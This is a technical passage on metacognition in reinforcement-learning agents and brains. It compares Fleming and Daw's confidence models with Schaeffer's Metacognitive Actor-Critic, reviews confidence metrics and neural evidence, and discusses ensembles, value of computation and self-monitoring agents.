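Fleming and Daw set out three ways in which someone could arrive at confidence in a two-way choice. A stimulus moves left (d = −1) or right (d = 1) with equal probability. It produces a noisy internal sample of evidence, X_act. The person answers "right" (a = 1) if the sample is above zero and "left" (a = −1) otherwise. Her confidence, z, is the probability that her answer matches the stimulus, given her internal evidence X and the answer:

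z = P(a = d | X, a)

In the first-order model, a single sample serves for both the choice and the confidence. It comes from a bell curve with mean d and variance σ²:

X_act ~ N(d, σ²), with X_conf = X_act

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the stimulus moved right:

P(d = 1 | X_conf) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_conf / σ²))

If σ is 1, a sample of +0.5 makes "right" 73 per cent probable, so the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. A sample of −0.5 leads her to answer "left" with the same confidence. She always picks the side that the sample favours, so her confidence can't fall below 0.5 and she can never think that her answer is probably wrong.

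The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice:

X_conf = X_act + X_new, with X_new ~ N(d, σ²)

Rabbitt's committee can be expressed mathematically. If the first sample is +0.2, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.60. A new sample of −1.0 then brings the total to −0.8 and lowers the probability that the stimulus moved right to 0.17, so she now believes she made a mistake.

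In the second-order model, choosing and judging use two different but correlated samples. Both have mean d. Their variances are σ_act² and σ_conf², and their covariance is ρσ_actσ_conf, where ρ is the correlation between them. The judging process has access to X_conf and to the answer, but not to X_act. It is in the position of someone who watches the same screen as another person and has to say whether that person answered correctly. Bayes' rule combines the two clues:

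P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) · P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the judge's own evidence indicates about the stimulus. The second is the probability that the other person would give this answer if the stimulus moved in direction d. Since the judge can't observe X_act, the model averages over its possible values:

P(a | X_conf, d) = ∫ P(a | X_act) · P(X_act | X_conf, d) dX_act

Suppose both standard deviations are 1, ρ is 0.6, the answer is "left" and X_conf is +1. From X_conf alone, the judge gives "left" a probability of only 0.12. But the answer is also evidence that the stimulus moved left, because when X_conf is +1, the answer "left" has a probability of 0.40 if the stimulus moved left and only 0.11 if it moved right. Combining the two pieces of evidence gives a confidence of 0.34, which is below 0.5, so the judge still classifies the answer as a probable error. If X_conf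 is 0, it favours neither side, and confidence is 0.69 because the judge's calculation takes into account that the answers are usually right.

| Model | Evidence behind confidence | Can confidence fall below 0.5? | Does answering change confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The sample that determined the choice | No | No |
| Post-decisional | The same sample plus later evidence | Yes | No |
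| Second-order | A separate, correlated sample plus the answer itself | Yes | Yes |

In the second-order model, people can detect their own errors only if the sample that drives the choice and the sample used to judge it are partly independent. If the two samples are equally noisy, they become identical as their correlation ρ approaches 1, and the model reduces to the first-order one. A higher correlation therefore makes people worse at noticing their errors, even though they choose as well as before.

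All three models reproduce the familiar finding that stronger stimuli typically make people more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, so this finding doesn't help choose between them. Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer changes confidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence distinguished right from wrong decisions better in people who rated it after deciding than in people who rated it before. Confidence was also lower overall after a decision, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fleming and Daw don't claim that people always judge themselves as the second-order model describes.

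The objection about the left hand and the right hand was aimed at this second-order model, but it has less force if X_conf arrives later, which the model allows. If both samples are available at the time of the choice, an ideal decision-maker would combine them. In the example above, averaging them would raise accuracy from 84 to 87 per cent. Leaving X_conf out of the choice therefore loses little accuracy here, and someone under time pressure might reasonably do so.

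### Schaeffer's answer and the experiment

In Schaeffer's explanation, an agent can detect its own errors without feedback because judging actions is easier to learn than choosing them. Even with the same input as the actor, a critic may already recognise an action as bad while the actor still favours it.

To test this, Schaeffer trained an agent on a simple perceptual task. In each trial, the agent received a sequence of paired noisy numbers, one for the left side and one for the right. The numbers averaged above zero on one side and zero on the other, and the agent had to say which side had the higher average. The agent consisted of three separate LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. One produced the state value V, another produced the policy, and the third, which also received the chosen action as input, produced the action value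 Q. Schaeffer defined the agent's confidence as Q − V and counted a negative value as a detected error.

Schaeffer adjusted the strength of the signal until the actor chose correctly in 69 per cent of trials. The critic flagged 48 per cent of the errors, and about 62 per cent of its flags were right. Per hundred trials, the results come to roughly this:

| | Flagged as an error | Not flagged | Total |
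|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Correct choice | 9 | 60 | 69 |

The critic's flags were right twice as often as flags placed at random, which would be right in 31 per cent of cases. The agent received no new stimulus or feedback after its choice, so it detected some of its errors on its own, which an ordinary first-order observer can't do.

The actor can make two kinds of error. Sometimes it favours the correct side but picks the wrong one by chance, because it samples from its policy. Such a slip can be detected without a critic, from the low probability of the chosen action. In other cases the actor favours the wrong side, and only the critic can detect the error. Schaeffer found that the actor had given many of the wrong actions the critic detected a probability above 90 per cent. These can't be slips, and they are the best evidence that the critic had learned something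 the actor had not.

They are also the cases in which the test is most fragile. With two actions, a and b, and a policy that chooses a with probability p,

Q(a) − V = (1 − p) · (Q(a) − Q(b))

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the critic gives the chosen side a score of 0.3 and the other side 0.7. If the actor chose with probability 0.05, the chosen side's score is 0.38 below V. If it chose with probability 0.95, the score is only 0.02 below V. Since separate networks estimate Q and V, an error of a few hundredths in either could create or remove the flag in that case. The overall rate of 62 per cent doesn't show how reliable the flags are among these high-probability choices.

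A choice can also be wrong without being a poor one, because the numbers are noisy and in some trials the evidence favours the wrong side. An agent that follows the evidence in those trials makes an error that no critic with the same input could detect. Conversely, some of the nine false alarms may have been poor choices that happened to be correct. Without an ideal observer's score on the same stimuli, it is hard to say whether detecting 48 per cent of the errors is good or bad.

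### Does the experiment support the theory?

The experiment showed that a critic can contain usable information that the actor lacks. It did not test the full loop, because each trial had only one candidate. The task also did not require an actor, since with only two actions the agent could have scored both and picked the higher. The design prevented the agent from using the critic's output to change its choice. If the agent had switched to the other action whenever the critic flagged its choice, it would have turned 15 errors into correct choices and 9 correct choices into errors, raising its accuracy from 69 to about 75 per cent.

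With more than two actions, the puzzle is more realistic but the test for errors is weaker. An action whose true value is below V must have at least one better alternative, because V is an average. But an action above V can also have a better alternative, as when the delivery robot's middle route had an advantage of +0.6 although the left route was better. This can't happen with two actions, because the worse one can never be above the average. Schaeffer tested the criterion on a two-action task, the kind that suits it best.

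Schaeffer's critic also differs from Fleming and Daw's judge in how it uses the action. The judge treats the action as evidence about the stimulus, by inferring what the decision-maker probably saw, while the critic receives the action only to score it. Training might teach the critic to use the action as a clue to the stimulus, since the actor's choices are usually right, but the design doesn't require this and Schaeffer didn't test for it. One test would be to compare the critic's scores with those of a critic trained on randomly chosen actions, which carry no information about the stimulus.

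The two accounts are also compatible in another respect, more so than Schaeffer suggests. Three separately trained networks will process the same input differently, and their internal states will correlate imperfectly. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the actor's state is X_act, the critic's is X_conf, and their correlation, ρ, is below 1. Fleming and Daw deliberately leave open where the two samples come from. Schaeffer's learning algorithms are one possible source, so the experiment can count as a way of building part of a second-order system.

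The theory has difficulty explaining how people detect errors in tasks they have practiced. If the actor learns to choose the action with the highest Q every time, Q − V can no longer be negative, and the agent is back at the first-order model's limit. But people in letter tasks know the rule and still detect their errors. LoTemplio and colleagues report that the ERN even grows as people learn a task. Schaeffer's formula can explain this growth if the errors are slips, because V rises with skill and a slip then falls further below it. However, such slips are due to haste or chance, not to a critic that has learned more than the actor, so the theory fits better where someone is still learning.

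Schaeffer suggests that in OCD the actor keeps selecting actions that the critic rates as bad, which would explain why patients have a larger error-related negativity (ERN). In an ordinary actor-critic agent, however, the critic's low scores would gradually train the actor to stop. If the actor keeps choosing these actions for years, we also need to explain why it doesn't learn.

Schaeffer left the biological predictions for later work, including that Q − V would behave like the ERN and that adding noise to the actor or the critic would disrupt either choice or confidence, but not both. After training, part of the second prediction follows from the design, because noise in a separate Q network can't affect the choices of an actor that doesn't use it. During training, choice and confidence would be harder to disrupt separately, because the actor learns from the critic. In an online summary,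 Schaeffer also announced agents for gridworlds (simple mazes made of squares) that would learn significantly faster than ordinary actor-critic agents, but gave no results for them.

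## Confidence and how it differs from predicted value

The Metacognitive Actor-Critic's confidence in a choice is Q − V, the advantage of the chosen action. An advantage is an amount of reward, whereas Fleming and Daw define confidence as the probability that one's choice is correct. The two often rise and fall together, but they can diverge widely.

### Four quantities

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction with only two routes and goes left. Four different quantities describe this choice:

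- its value, Q: the return that the robot can expect from going left;
- its advantage, Q − V: how much better this is than the robot's average behaviour at the junction;
- confidence: the probability that left really is the better route;
- uncertainty: how far the estimate of Q may be from the true value.

Suppose the robot's battery is failing. Both routes will now cause serious delays, but the left one passes a charging point, so it returns −20 and the right one −60. Many similar trips support both figures, so the robot should be almost certain that left is correct, even though its value is very low. On another day, two equally quick routes both return 12. The value is good, but the robot has no grounds for preferring either route, so its confidence should be about 0.5. This low confidence is harmless because both routes have the same return. Finally, in a warehouse the robot has never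 visited, the critic outputs 18 for left and 10 for right. The value is high and the gap is wide, but both figures are extrapolations, so the probability that left is better may be only a little above 0.5.

| Situation | Probability of going left | Q(left) | Q(right) | Advantage of left | Confidence in left | Uncertainty of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing battery | 0.9 | −20 | −60 | +4 | Close to 1 | Low |
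| Two equal routes | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | About 0.5 | Low |
| New warehouse | 0.5 | 18 | 10 | +4 | A little above 0.5 | High |

The advantage is +4 in both cases, but the robot should be nearly certain of its choice with the failing battery and close to guessing in the new warehouse.

Confidence also depends on what counts as correct. At the robot's original junction, left always returned 12 and the middle route averaged 10, so left was the better decision. But the fire door was open on half of all trips, and on those trips the middle route would have returned 16. An agent could be certain that left is better on average and still expect the middle route to return more half the time.

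### Why advantage is a poor measure of confidence

With two actions, V is the average of their scores weighted by the policy, so the advantage of action a is (1 − p) · (Q(a) − Q(b)), where p is the probability of choosing a. The difference in scores comes from the critic, but the multiplier 1 − p comes only from the actor. This multiplier shrinks towards zero as the actor becomes more likely to choose a, whether or not a is the better action.

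Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the critic scores the chosen side at 0.9 and the other side at 0.1. While the actor chooses at random, the advantage of the chosen side is +0.40. Once the actor picks that side 90 per cent of the time, the advantage falls to +0.08, and at 99 per cent it is +0.008. The critic's scores do not change. If anything, the agent has more reason for confidence at the end, because its actor and critic now agree.

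Reading advantage as confidence can put decisions in the wrong order. In a harder trial, the critic might give the two sides 0.6 and 0.4 while the actor is undecided, so the higher-scored side has an advantage of +0.10. A reader would then trust this near-guess more than the choice with a score of 0.9 that the actor makes 90 per cent of the time.

Dividing the advantage by 1 − p would recover the critic's comparison but also magnify errors. At p = 0.95, a discrepancy of 0.02 between the networks for Q and V would become 0.40.

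Because rewards in this task are 1 and 0, the expected return of a choice equals the probability that it is correct. An accurate Q would therefore be a confidence in Fleming and Daw's sense, and the agent could use a simpler rule that flags an error whenever Q falls below 0.5, without using V. This depends on the reward values, because if a correct answer earned 2, both Q and the advantage would double while the probability of being correct stayed the same.

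In longer tasks, Q doesn't measure confidence in a particular step, even when the reward for success is 1. In Biré and colleagues' web agent, Q is roughly the chance of completing the task. On a nearly hopeless task, even the best click might have a Q of 0.05. That low score would be a good forecast of failure, but it wouldn't indicate that the click was a mistake.

### How researchers measure confidence

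Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually sort decisions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its decisions that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more decisions.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives an example with two models. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time and always states a confidence of 90 per cent, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80 per cent of the time and states 95 per cent when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong, which gives a calibration error of 0.16. B's wrong answers can all be identified by their lower confidence, but A's can't because its confidence never changes. Dayan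 (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares the first case to a forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day of the year.

The area under the type 2 curve measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from errors. The curve plots the share of correct decisions above a confidence threshold against the share of errors above it, as the threshold moves along the whole scale. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, so it is 0.5 if confidence separates the two no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Cacioli found areas between 0.76 and 0.85 for four small language models answering trivia questions, with the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the measure of confidence.

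General overconfidence doesn't affect this area, but task difficulty does, as *The future of metacognition research* points out. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* explains that this is because people detect their own mistakes much more easily on easy tasks than on hard ones. A person with a larger area may therefore simply be better at the task.

Meta-d′ was meant to solve this problem by putting confidence on the same scale as performance. If leftward and rightward stimuli each produce evidence that follows a bell curve, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. For someone with no preference for either answer, an accuracy of 69 per cent corresponds to a d′ of 1, and 84 per cent to a d′ of 2. To find meta-d′, researchers calculate the d′ at which an ideal observer, rating its confidence from the same evidence it used to choose, would give ratings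 as informative as the person's. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. It is 1 if the ratings are exactly as good as the choices allow, lower if information is lost on the way to the rating, and higher if the ratings use information that the choices did not.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large human datasets. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev lowered the confidence on a few correct trials and raised it on a few errors. But meta-d′ and the type 2 area depended heavily on difficulty, both rising by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition. The M-ratio removed most of this dependence, with a slight overcorrection, but its reliability was poor. Even with 400 trials per day, people's scores on different days correlated at only 0.42. *Measuring metacognitive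 performance* also reports that the M-ratio has poor reliability and still depends somewhat on performance.

Poor reliability is less of a problem for a machine, because an experimenter can freeze the agent and run as many trials as necessary. The dependence on performance is a bigger problem, because an agent's accuracy rises during training, and its type 2 area may rise too even if the critic's judgement of its actions hasn't improved.

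Dayan criticises meta-d′ because it does not capture how finely people can grade their confidence. Being able to tell an 82 per cent chance of being right from an 87 per cent chance normally doesn't improve a person's score. Dayan proposes measuring how much a rating reduces the uncertainty about whether the choice was correct. One participant in a visual experiment was right in 415 of 420 choices made with high confidence and in 440 of 578 made with low confidence. An observer who hasn't seen the rating has 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a choice was correct, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Seeing the rating reduces this by 0.094 bits, or 16 per cent.

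Cacioli uses this measure for language models because meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, and a free-text answer isn't one. Forcing such answers into the formula makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli's paper also shows how much these measures depend on accurate marking. Its earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but the marking program had rejected many correct answers contained in longer sentences and missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers. With better marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

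### Applying the measures to the Metacognitive Actor-Critic

Schaeffer doesn't report d′ or meta-d′ for the agent, but the published percentages are enough to estimate both. The following arithmetic is not in the paper and assumes bell curves of equal width and no preference for left or right.

1. The actor was correct in 69 per cent of trials, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.
2. The critic flagged 48 per cent of the errors and 13 per cent of the correct choices.
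3. An ideal observer that uses only the evidence behind its choice can still flag its least certain choices. With a d′ of 1, it would have to flag every choice whose evidence lies within half a standard deviation of the boundary to catch 48 per cent of its errors. It would then also flag about 28 per cent of its correct choices.
4. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 that caught 48 per cent of its errors would flag only about 13 per cent of its correct choices, as Schaeffer's critic did. Meta-d′ is therefore about 2, and so is the M-ratio.

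On Dayan's measure, the flag removes about 0.10 bits, or 11 per cent, of the uncertainty about whether the choice was correct. Cacioli's language models reached 15 to 30 per cent on trivia questions, but with eight levels of confidence instead of two, which tends to raise the figure.

An M-ratio of 2 shows that the critic's output contained information that the agent's choices did not use. But the actor may have had some of that information itself and failed to use it because it chose partly at random. For example, suppose an actor's evidence always makes one side 80 per cent probable, and the actor picks that side 80 per cent of the time. It will be wrong in 16 per cent of trials after picking the less probable side, and in another 16 per cent after picking the more probable side. A monitor with exactly the same evidence that flags every choice of the less probable side will catch half of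 the errors and flag only 4 of every 68 correct choices, or 6 per cent.

In a more realistic version, the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial, and the actor still picks each side with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence, that the side is correct. If the actor is correct 69 per cent of the time, the monitor again catches half of the errors and flags about 10 per cent of the correct choices. That is slightly better than Schaeffer's critic, although the monitor has no information that the actor lacks.

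The overall percentages are therefore weaker evidence for Schaeffer's theory than the M-ratio suggests, and the detected errors that the actor had chosen with high probability are stronger evidence. To settle the question, one could make the trained actor always take its most probable action, then measure d′ and meta-d′ again. If meta-d′ still exceeded d′ without random slips, the excess would have to come from the critic.

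Schaeffer's single cut-off at zero also gives only one point on the type 2 curve, with 87 per cent of the correct choices and 52 per cent of the errors above the threshold. The area under the curve could be anything from 0.42 to 0.93, depending on the rest of the curve. Meta-d′ fills in the rest by assuming bell curves, but one point is not enough to test that assumption. The flags also don't show whether an advantage of −0.3 is a stronger sign of error than one of −0.01, and it might not be, because the size of the advantage depends so much on the actor's probabilities.

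### Confidence and value in the brain

Animals can't state their confidence, so experimenters infer it from their behavior. Cortese (2021) explains in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning* that experimenters can offer a safe option or measure how long a rat will wait for a reward that comes only if it chose correctly. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that rats' waiting times reflect confidence much more accurately than their reaction times do.

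Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort odours into two categories. Odours closer to the boundary between the categories were harder to sort. Many single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, fired as models of confidence predicted. When the reward was delayed, the rats waited longer for it on trials where they should have been more confident.

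A neuron that had only learned how often each odour led to a reward would represent a predicted value, and its activity might look like confidence. Kepecs and colleagues found that this explanation did not readily account for the firing they recorded. They concluded that relatively simple operations are enough to compute confidence, which some researchers had thought required conscious awareness.

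Other signals combine confidence with value. Dopamine neurons are known for signalling the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, much like the error term δ in an actor-critic agent. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) recorded these neurons in monkeys judging ambiguous stimuli. The responses reflected the average reward for a stimulus and also predicted whether the monkey would judge it correctly on that trial. They appeared before the monkey began its choice and varied with both the size of the reward and the confidence of getting it.

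In a later study of mice, Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, give a formula for this combination:

predicted value of the chosen option = sensory confidence × learned value

In the simplest case, predicted value (Q) is confidence multiplied by reward size, so one can't replace the other. A 90 per cent chance of two drops of water and a 60 per cent chance of three drops both have a predicted value of 1.8 drops, so an observer who knows only the predicted value can't work out the confidence. Lak and colleagues found that activity in both dopamine neurons and the medial prefrontal cortex matched predicted value before the outcome, but that only the prefrontal activity played a causal role.

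Signals that differ between correct choices and errors don't necessarily represent confidence. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* describes such a difference in mice before the outcome. It also warns that one relationship between stimulus strength, choice and confidence that researchers have used to identify confidence signals does not always hold.

The parts of the brain that make choices and judge them seem to overlap. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex that accumulate evidence for a decision. Shortly before the monkey reported its choice, these neurons also carried information about whether the choice was correct. *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes evidence that one region of the human brain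 carries both value and confidence. Schaeffer's three separate networks therefore at best simplify how the brain is organised, though even overlapping groups of neurons could learn to choose and to judge in different ways.

The brain may also process confidence in a decision differently from confidence in an estimate. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* compares two earlier experiments. In one, people chose between snacks, and their confidence in the choice was related to activity in both the ventromedial and the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. In the other, people rated their confidence in a value estimate, and only ventromedial activity was related to that confidence. This suggests that the two regions have different roles, but the results come from separate studies with different tasks.

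People's confidence also depends partly on value. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, participants learned by trial and error which choices won them money or avoided losing it. They performed equally well in both cases but were less confident when avoiding losses. The bias persisted in a second experiment, which rewarded participants for reporting confidence accurately. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found the same bias in 40 people, again with no difference in accuracy between gains and losses.

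Treating Q as confidence leads to a more extreme version of this mistake. A person avoiding a loss is somewhat less confident than she should be, but the robot with the failing battery would have a "confidence" of −20 in a choice that is almost certainly right.

### How critics can estimate their own uncertainty

Engineers have two main ways of finding out how reliable a critic's score is, and they measure different kinds of uncertainty.

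One method is to train the critic to predict a distribution of returns instead of only the average. For the robot's original middle route, the critic would learn that returns of 16 and 4 are equally likely. More training will not reduce this uncertainty, because the robot cannot predict whether the fire door will be open. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty.

The other way is to train several critics, called an ensemble, from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The critics should converge on similar scores where training data are plentiful, but they may disagree widely in an unfamiliar warehouse because they have less relevant data to constrain them. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more experience can reduce.

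An ensemble can also estimate confidence, if all its members score all the candidate actions. The share of critics that rank an action highest is a rough estimate of the probability that it is the best one. This share can be high even if the critics disagree about how good the action is:

| | Q(left) | Q(right) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Critic 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Critic 3 | 16 | 14 |

The value of going left is uncertain here, with estimates from 8 to 16, but all three critics score left above right by the same margin. Their errors affect both routes equally and cancel out in the comparison, so the wide spread is no reason for an agent to hesitate. If all three critics had instead scored left at 12 but given right scores ranging from 9 to 15, the value of left would be well established but the choice would be doubtful.

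The main weakness of ensembles is that the critics may make the same mistakes. They usually have the same design and similar training data, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and produce similar scores that are far too high. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, particularly for unfamiliar actions like those the critic scored wrongly in Kim and colleagues' robot experiments.

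Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that many methods for estimating uncertainty assume independent examples, but each of an agent's decisions depends on what it has already done. They also note that some uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and that an agent cannot estimate this uncertainty by examining itself.

An agent's confidence can therefore be well calibrated at every step and still be misleading about its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the agent reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right in about 35 per cent of attempts. If the errors always occur together, so that each attempt is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it succeeds in 90 per cent.

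Lin and colleagues tested four language models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining results from all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. These tests measured what language models stated about themselves, so they are not direct evidence about ensembles or value distributions. But they show that a confidence score needs to be compared with very simple predictors before anyone relies on it.

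A critic avoids part of this problem because Q already covers everything that follows an action, so it doesn't have to be assembled from separate confidences for each step. If the reward is 1 for success, one can test the critic's calibration directly by collecting the decisions with a Q of about 0.7 and checking whether about 70 per cent of them led to success. The test should include only actions the agent executed, because the optimizer's curse makes even a critic that is well calibrated across all candidates overconfident about the ones it helps to select.

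## Control: whether self-assessment changes what the agent does

An agent can have an accurate score for every action without using the scores. Schaeffer's critic flagged about half of the actor's errors, but the agent's design included no way to act on them, so in Nelson and Narens's terms the agent had monitoring but no control.

A self-assessment can change behaviour in three ways. The delivery robot can use its scores to pick one of several routes. It can use them to decide whether to plan for longer before it sets off. Or it can conclude that no route is good enough, stay where it is and call a human.

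Each use needs different information. To pick a route, the robot needs only the order of the scores. To decide whether to call a human, it has to compare the best score with a fixed standard, which it can't do if the scores only rank the routes. To decide whether to plan for longer, it has to estimate how likely further planning is to change its choice, and it can't get that estimate from one score per route. A critic that is good enough for picking routes may therefore be useless for the other two decisions.

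### When more thinking is worth the time

Thinking pays if it improves the decision by more than the time costs. The difference is the value of computation:

value of computation = E[max Q_after(a)] − max Q_now(a) − cost of the time

The first term is the score the agent can expect its best action to have once it finishes thinking. The second is the score of its best action now.

Suppose the fire door on the robot's middle route now opens and shuts by a timetable. The robot has the timetable in memory and can work out whether the door will be open when it arrives. As before, the left route returns 12, and the middle route returns 16 or 4 with equal probability. Without the calculation, the robot goes left and gets 12. With it, the robot gets 16 half the time and otherwise goes left for 12, an average of 14 and a gain of 2. Since each minute reduces the return by 1, a half-minute calculation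 has a value of +1.5 and a three-minute calculation −1.

Uncertainty is a reason to think only if resolving it could change the choice. If the left route returned 17, the robot would be just as uncertain about the middle route as before, but the gain from thinking would be zero because the robot would go left whatever it found out.

The formula is hard to apply, partly because several computations can be valuable together even if none is valuable alone. Suppose the middle route has two doors, each open half the time, and returns 16 if both are open and 4 otherwise. Its expected return is 7. Learning that one door will be open raises this to 10, which is still below the 12 from the agent's current choice, so checking a single door never changes the choice. Checking both gives an average return of 13, a gain of 1, but an agent that looks only one computation ahead would check neither.

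The optimizer's curse also makes thinking look more useful than it is. With a noisy critic, the top score tends to rise as the agent draws more candidates, even if the actions are no better. An agent that mistakes this rise for a benefit of thinking will keep drawing candidates even when they don't improve its choice.

Calculating the exact value of a computation can also take longer than the computation itself. Callaway and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Learning to Select Computations* (2018). The gain from further thinking lies between the gain from one more computation and the gain from knowing everything, which are 0 and 1 in the two-door example. Their method learns from experience how to combine such quantities into an estimate, and it came close to the best possible performance on their test problems.

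### Agents that learn when to think

Reinforcement learning can also treat "think again" as one more action, with a price, and find out by trial and error when it pays. Hamrick and colleagues built such an agent, the metacontroller, in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, published in 2017. Its task was to fly a simulated spaceship to a mothership through the gravity of several planets, firing the engine only once, at the start. The agent worked in a loop:

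1. A controller proposes a direction and strength for the burst.
2. An "expert", such as a learned simulator of the physics, evaluates the proposal.
3. The agent stores the proposal and its evaluation in a memory, which informs the next proposal.
4. The metacontroller decides whether to fire the engine or consult an expert again, and if so, which one.

Each consultation carried a penalty, and training minimised the sum of these penalties and the error in the final flight. The metacontroller learned to consult the experts more often in harder scenes and to weigh an expert's reliability against the penalty for consulting it. Its combined penalties and error were lower than those of agents that followed a fixed procedure.

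The metacontroller is very close to the full loop of the Metacognitive Actor-Critic, in which earlier scores shape later proposals and the agent decides when to stop. Schaeffer tested only a single pass, so the metacontroller is better evidence that such a loop can work. However, it maps the scene and its memory directly to a decision to continue or stop, without producing a confidence estimate for its current proposal. An observer can therefore see how long it ran but can't directly see why it stopped.

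Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar applied a similar idea to people and rats in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024). Their agent is a recurrent neural network that has to find a hidden goal in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible before time runs out. At each step it can either move or imagine a route, by drawing a series of actions from its own policy and predicting where they lead. The imagined route is then fed back into the network, which changes the network's activity, and therefore its policy, without changing its connections. The first action of an imagined route became more probable if the route reached the goal and less probable if it didn't. Imagining a route takes less time than a physical step but still uses some of the limited time, so the agent has to learn when planning is worthwhile.

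People who navigated the same kind of maze paused for longer in some situations, such as when the goal was far away, and the agent tended to plan more in those same situations, although it had never trained on human data. Its imagined routes also resembled hippocampal replay, in which cells that represent places in a rat's surroundings fire in sequences that trace paths. Both the imagined and replayed paths tended to avoid the walls of the maze and lead to the goal. This resemblance fits the theory that the prefrontal cortex triggers replay when planning is likely to help, but it doesn't prove that brains learn when to plan in the way the agent does.

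### Monitoring signals that an agent ignored

Training directly rewarded both of these agents for good decisions about when to think. Designers more often add self-monitoring as a side task and leave the agent free to use the result. In a single-author preprint, *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) tested whether this approach helps.

Xie's agent was a small network of about 37,400 parameters that lived in a ring-shaped world, where it looked for food and avoided predators. The measure of performance was the amount of food it ate per death. The agent had three self-monitoring modules:

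- a metacognition module, which output a confidence value and a measure of surprise at changes in the agent's internal state;
- a self-model, which predicted that internal state five steps ahead;
- a duration module, which estimated how long each step "felt" and adjusted the discount factor γ accordingly.

In the add-on version, the agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs. Xie trained it 20 times from different random starting points. After 10,000 steps, it averaged 0.75 pieces of food per death, compared with 0.74 for an agent without the modules. The modules also didn't help when training lasted 50,000 steps, or in a harder world where the predators changed speed, some food was poisonous and the observations were noisy.

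The modules' outputs hardly varied. In one run that Xie examined in detail, confidence stayed at about 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the discount factor stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027. The standard deviation of confidence did not exceed 0.0051 in any of the 20 runs. When Xie shifted confidence by 0.5, the agent's action probabilities barely changed.

Xie's explanation is that the modules only re-encode information the agent already has, so nothing pushes it to use them. Training also never compared the confidence output with how the agent's decisions turned out. The metacognition module learned to predict the agent's next internal state, which can reduce surprise but doesn't make confidence track whether an action is good. Schaeffer's critic, by contrast, learned from returns. Xie's null result therefore doesn't show what an agent would do with a confidence signal that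 contained real information about its decisions.

Xie then wired the outputs into the agent's decisions. Low confidence now made it explore more, surprise triggered an exchange of information between parts of the network, and the self-model's predictions went straight into the policy. In the harder world, after 50,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| Version | Food per death (mean ± standard deviation) |
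|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules wired into the decision | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

The wired-in version had an advantage of d = 0.62 over the add-on version, where d is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. That effect is fairly large but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The advantage over the agent without self-monitoring was only d = 0.15 (p = 0.67), which is no evidence of a benefit.

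The wiring also doubled the policy's inputs, so extra capacity could explain some of the improvement. The larger network without any modules had the highest average. When Xie wired in one output at a time, the self-model's predictions gave 1.04 and confidence gave 0.96, so confidence contributed little even when the agent could not bypass it.

Xie concludes that self-monitoring should feed into the agent's decisions rather than run alongside them. Self-monitoring must affect decisions to improve them, but the experiment gives no sign that this is enough. The wired-in version may only have undone some mild harm from the add-ons, whose side tasks competed with the main task for the same network.

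### Confidence and declining to answer

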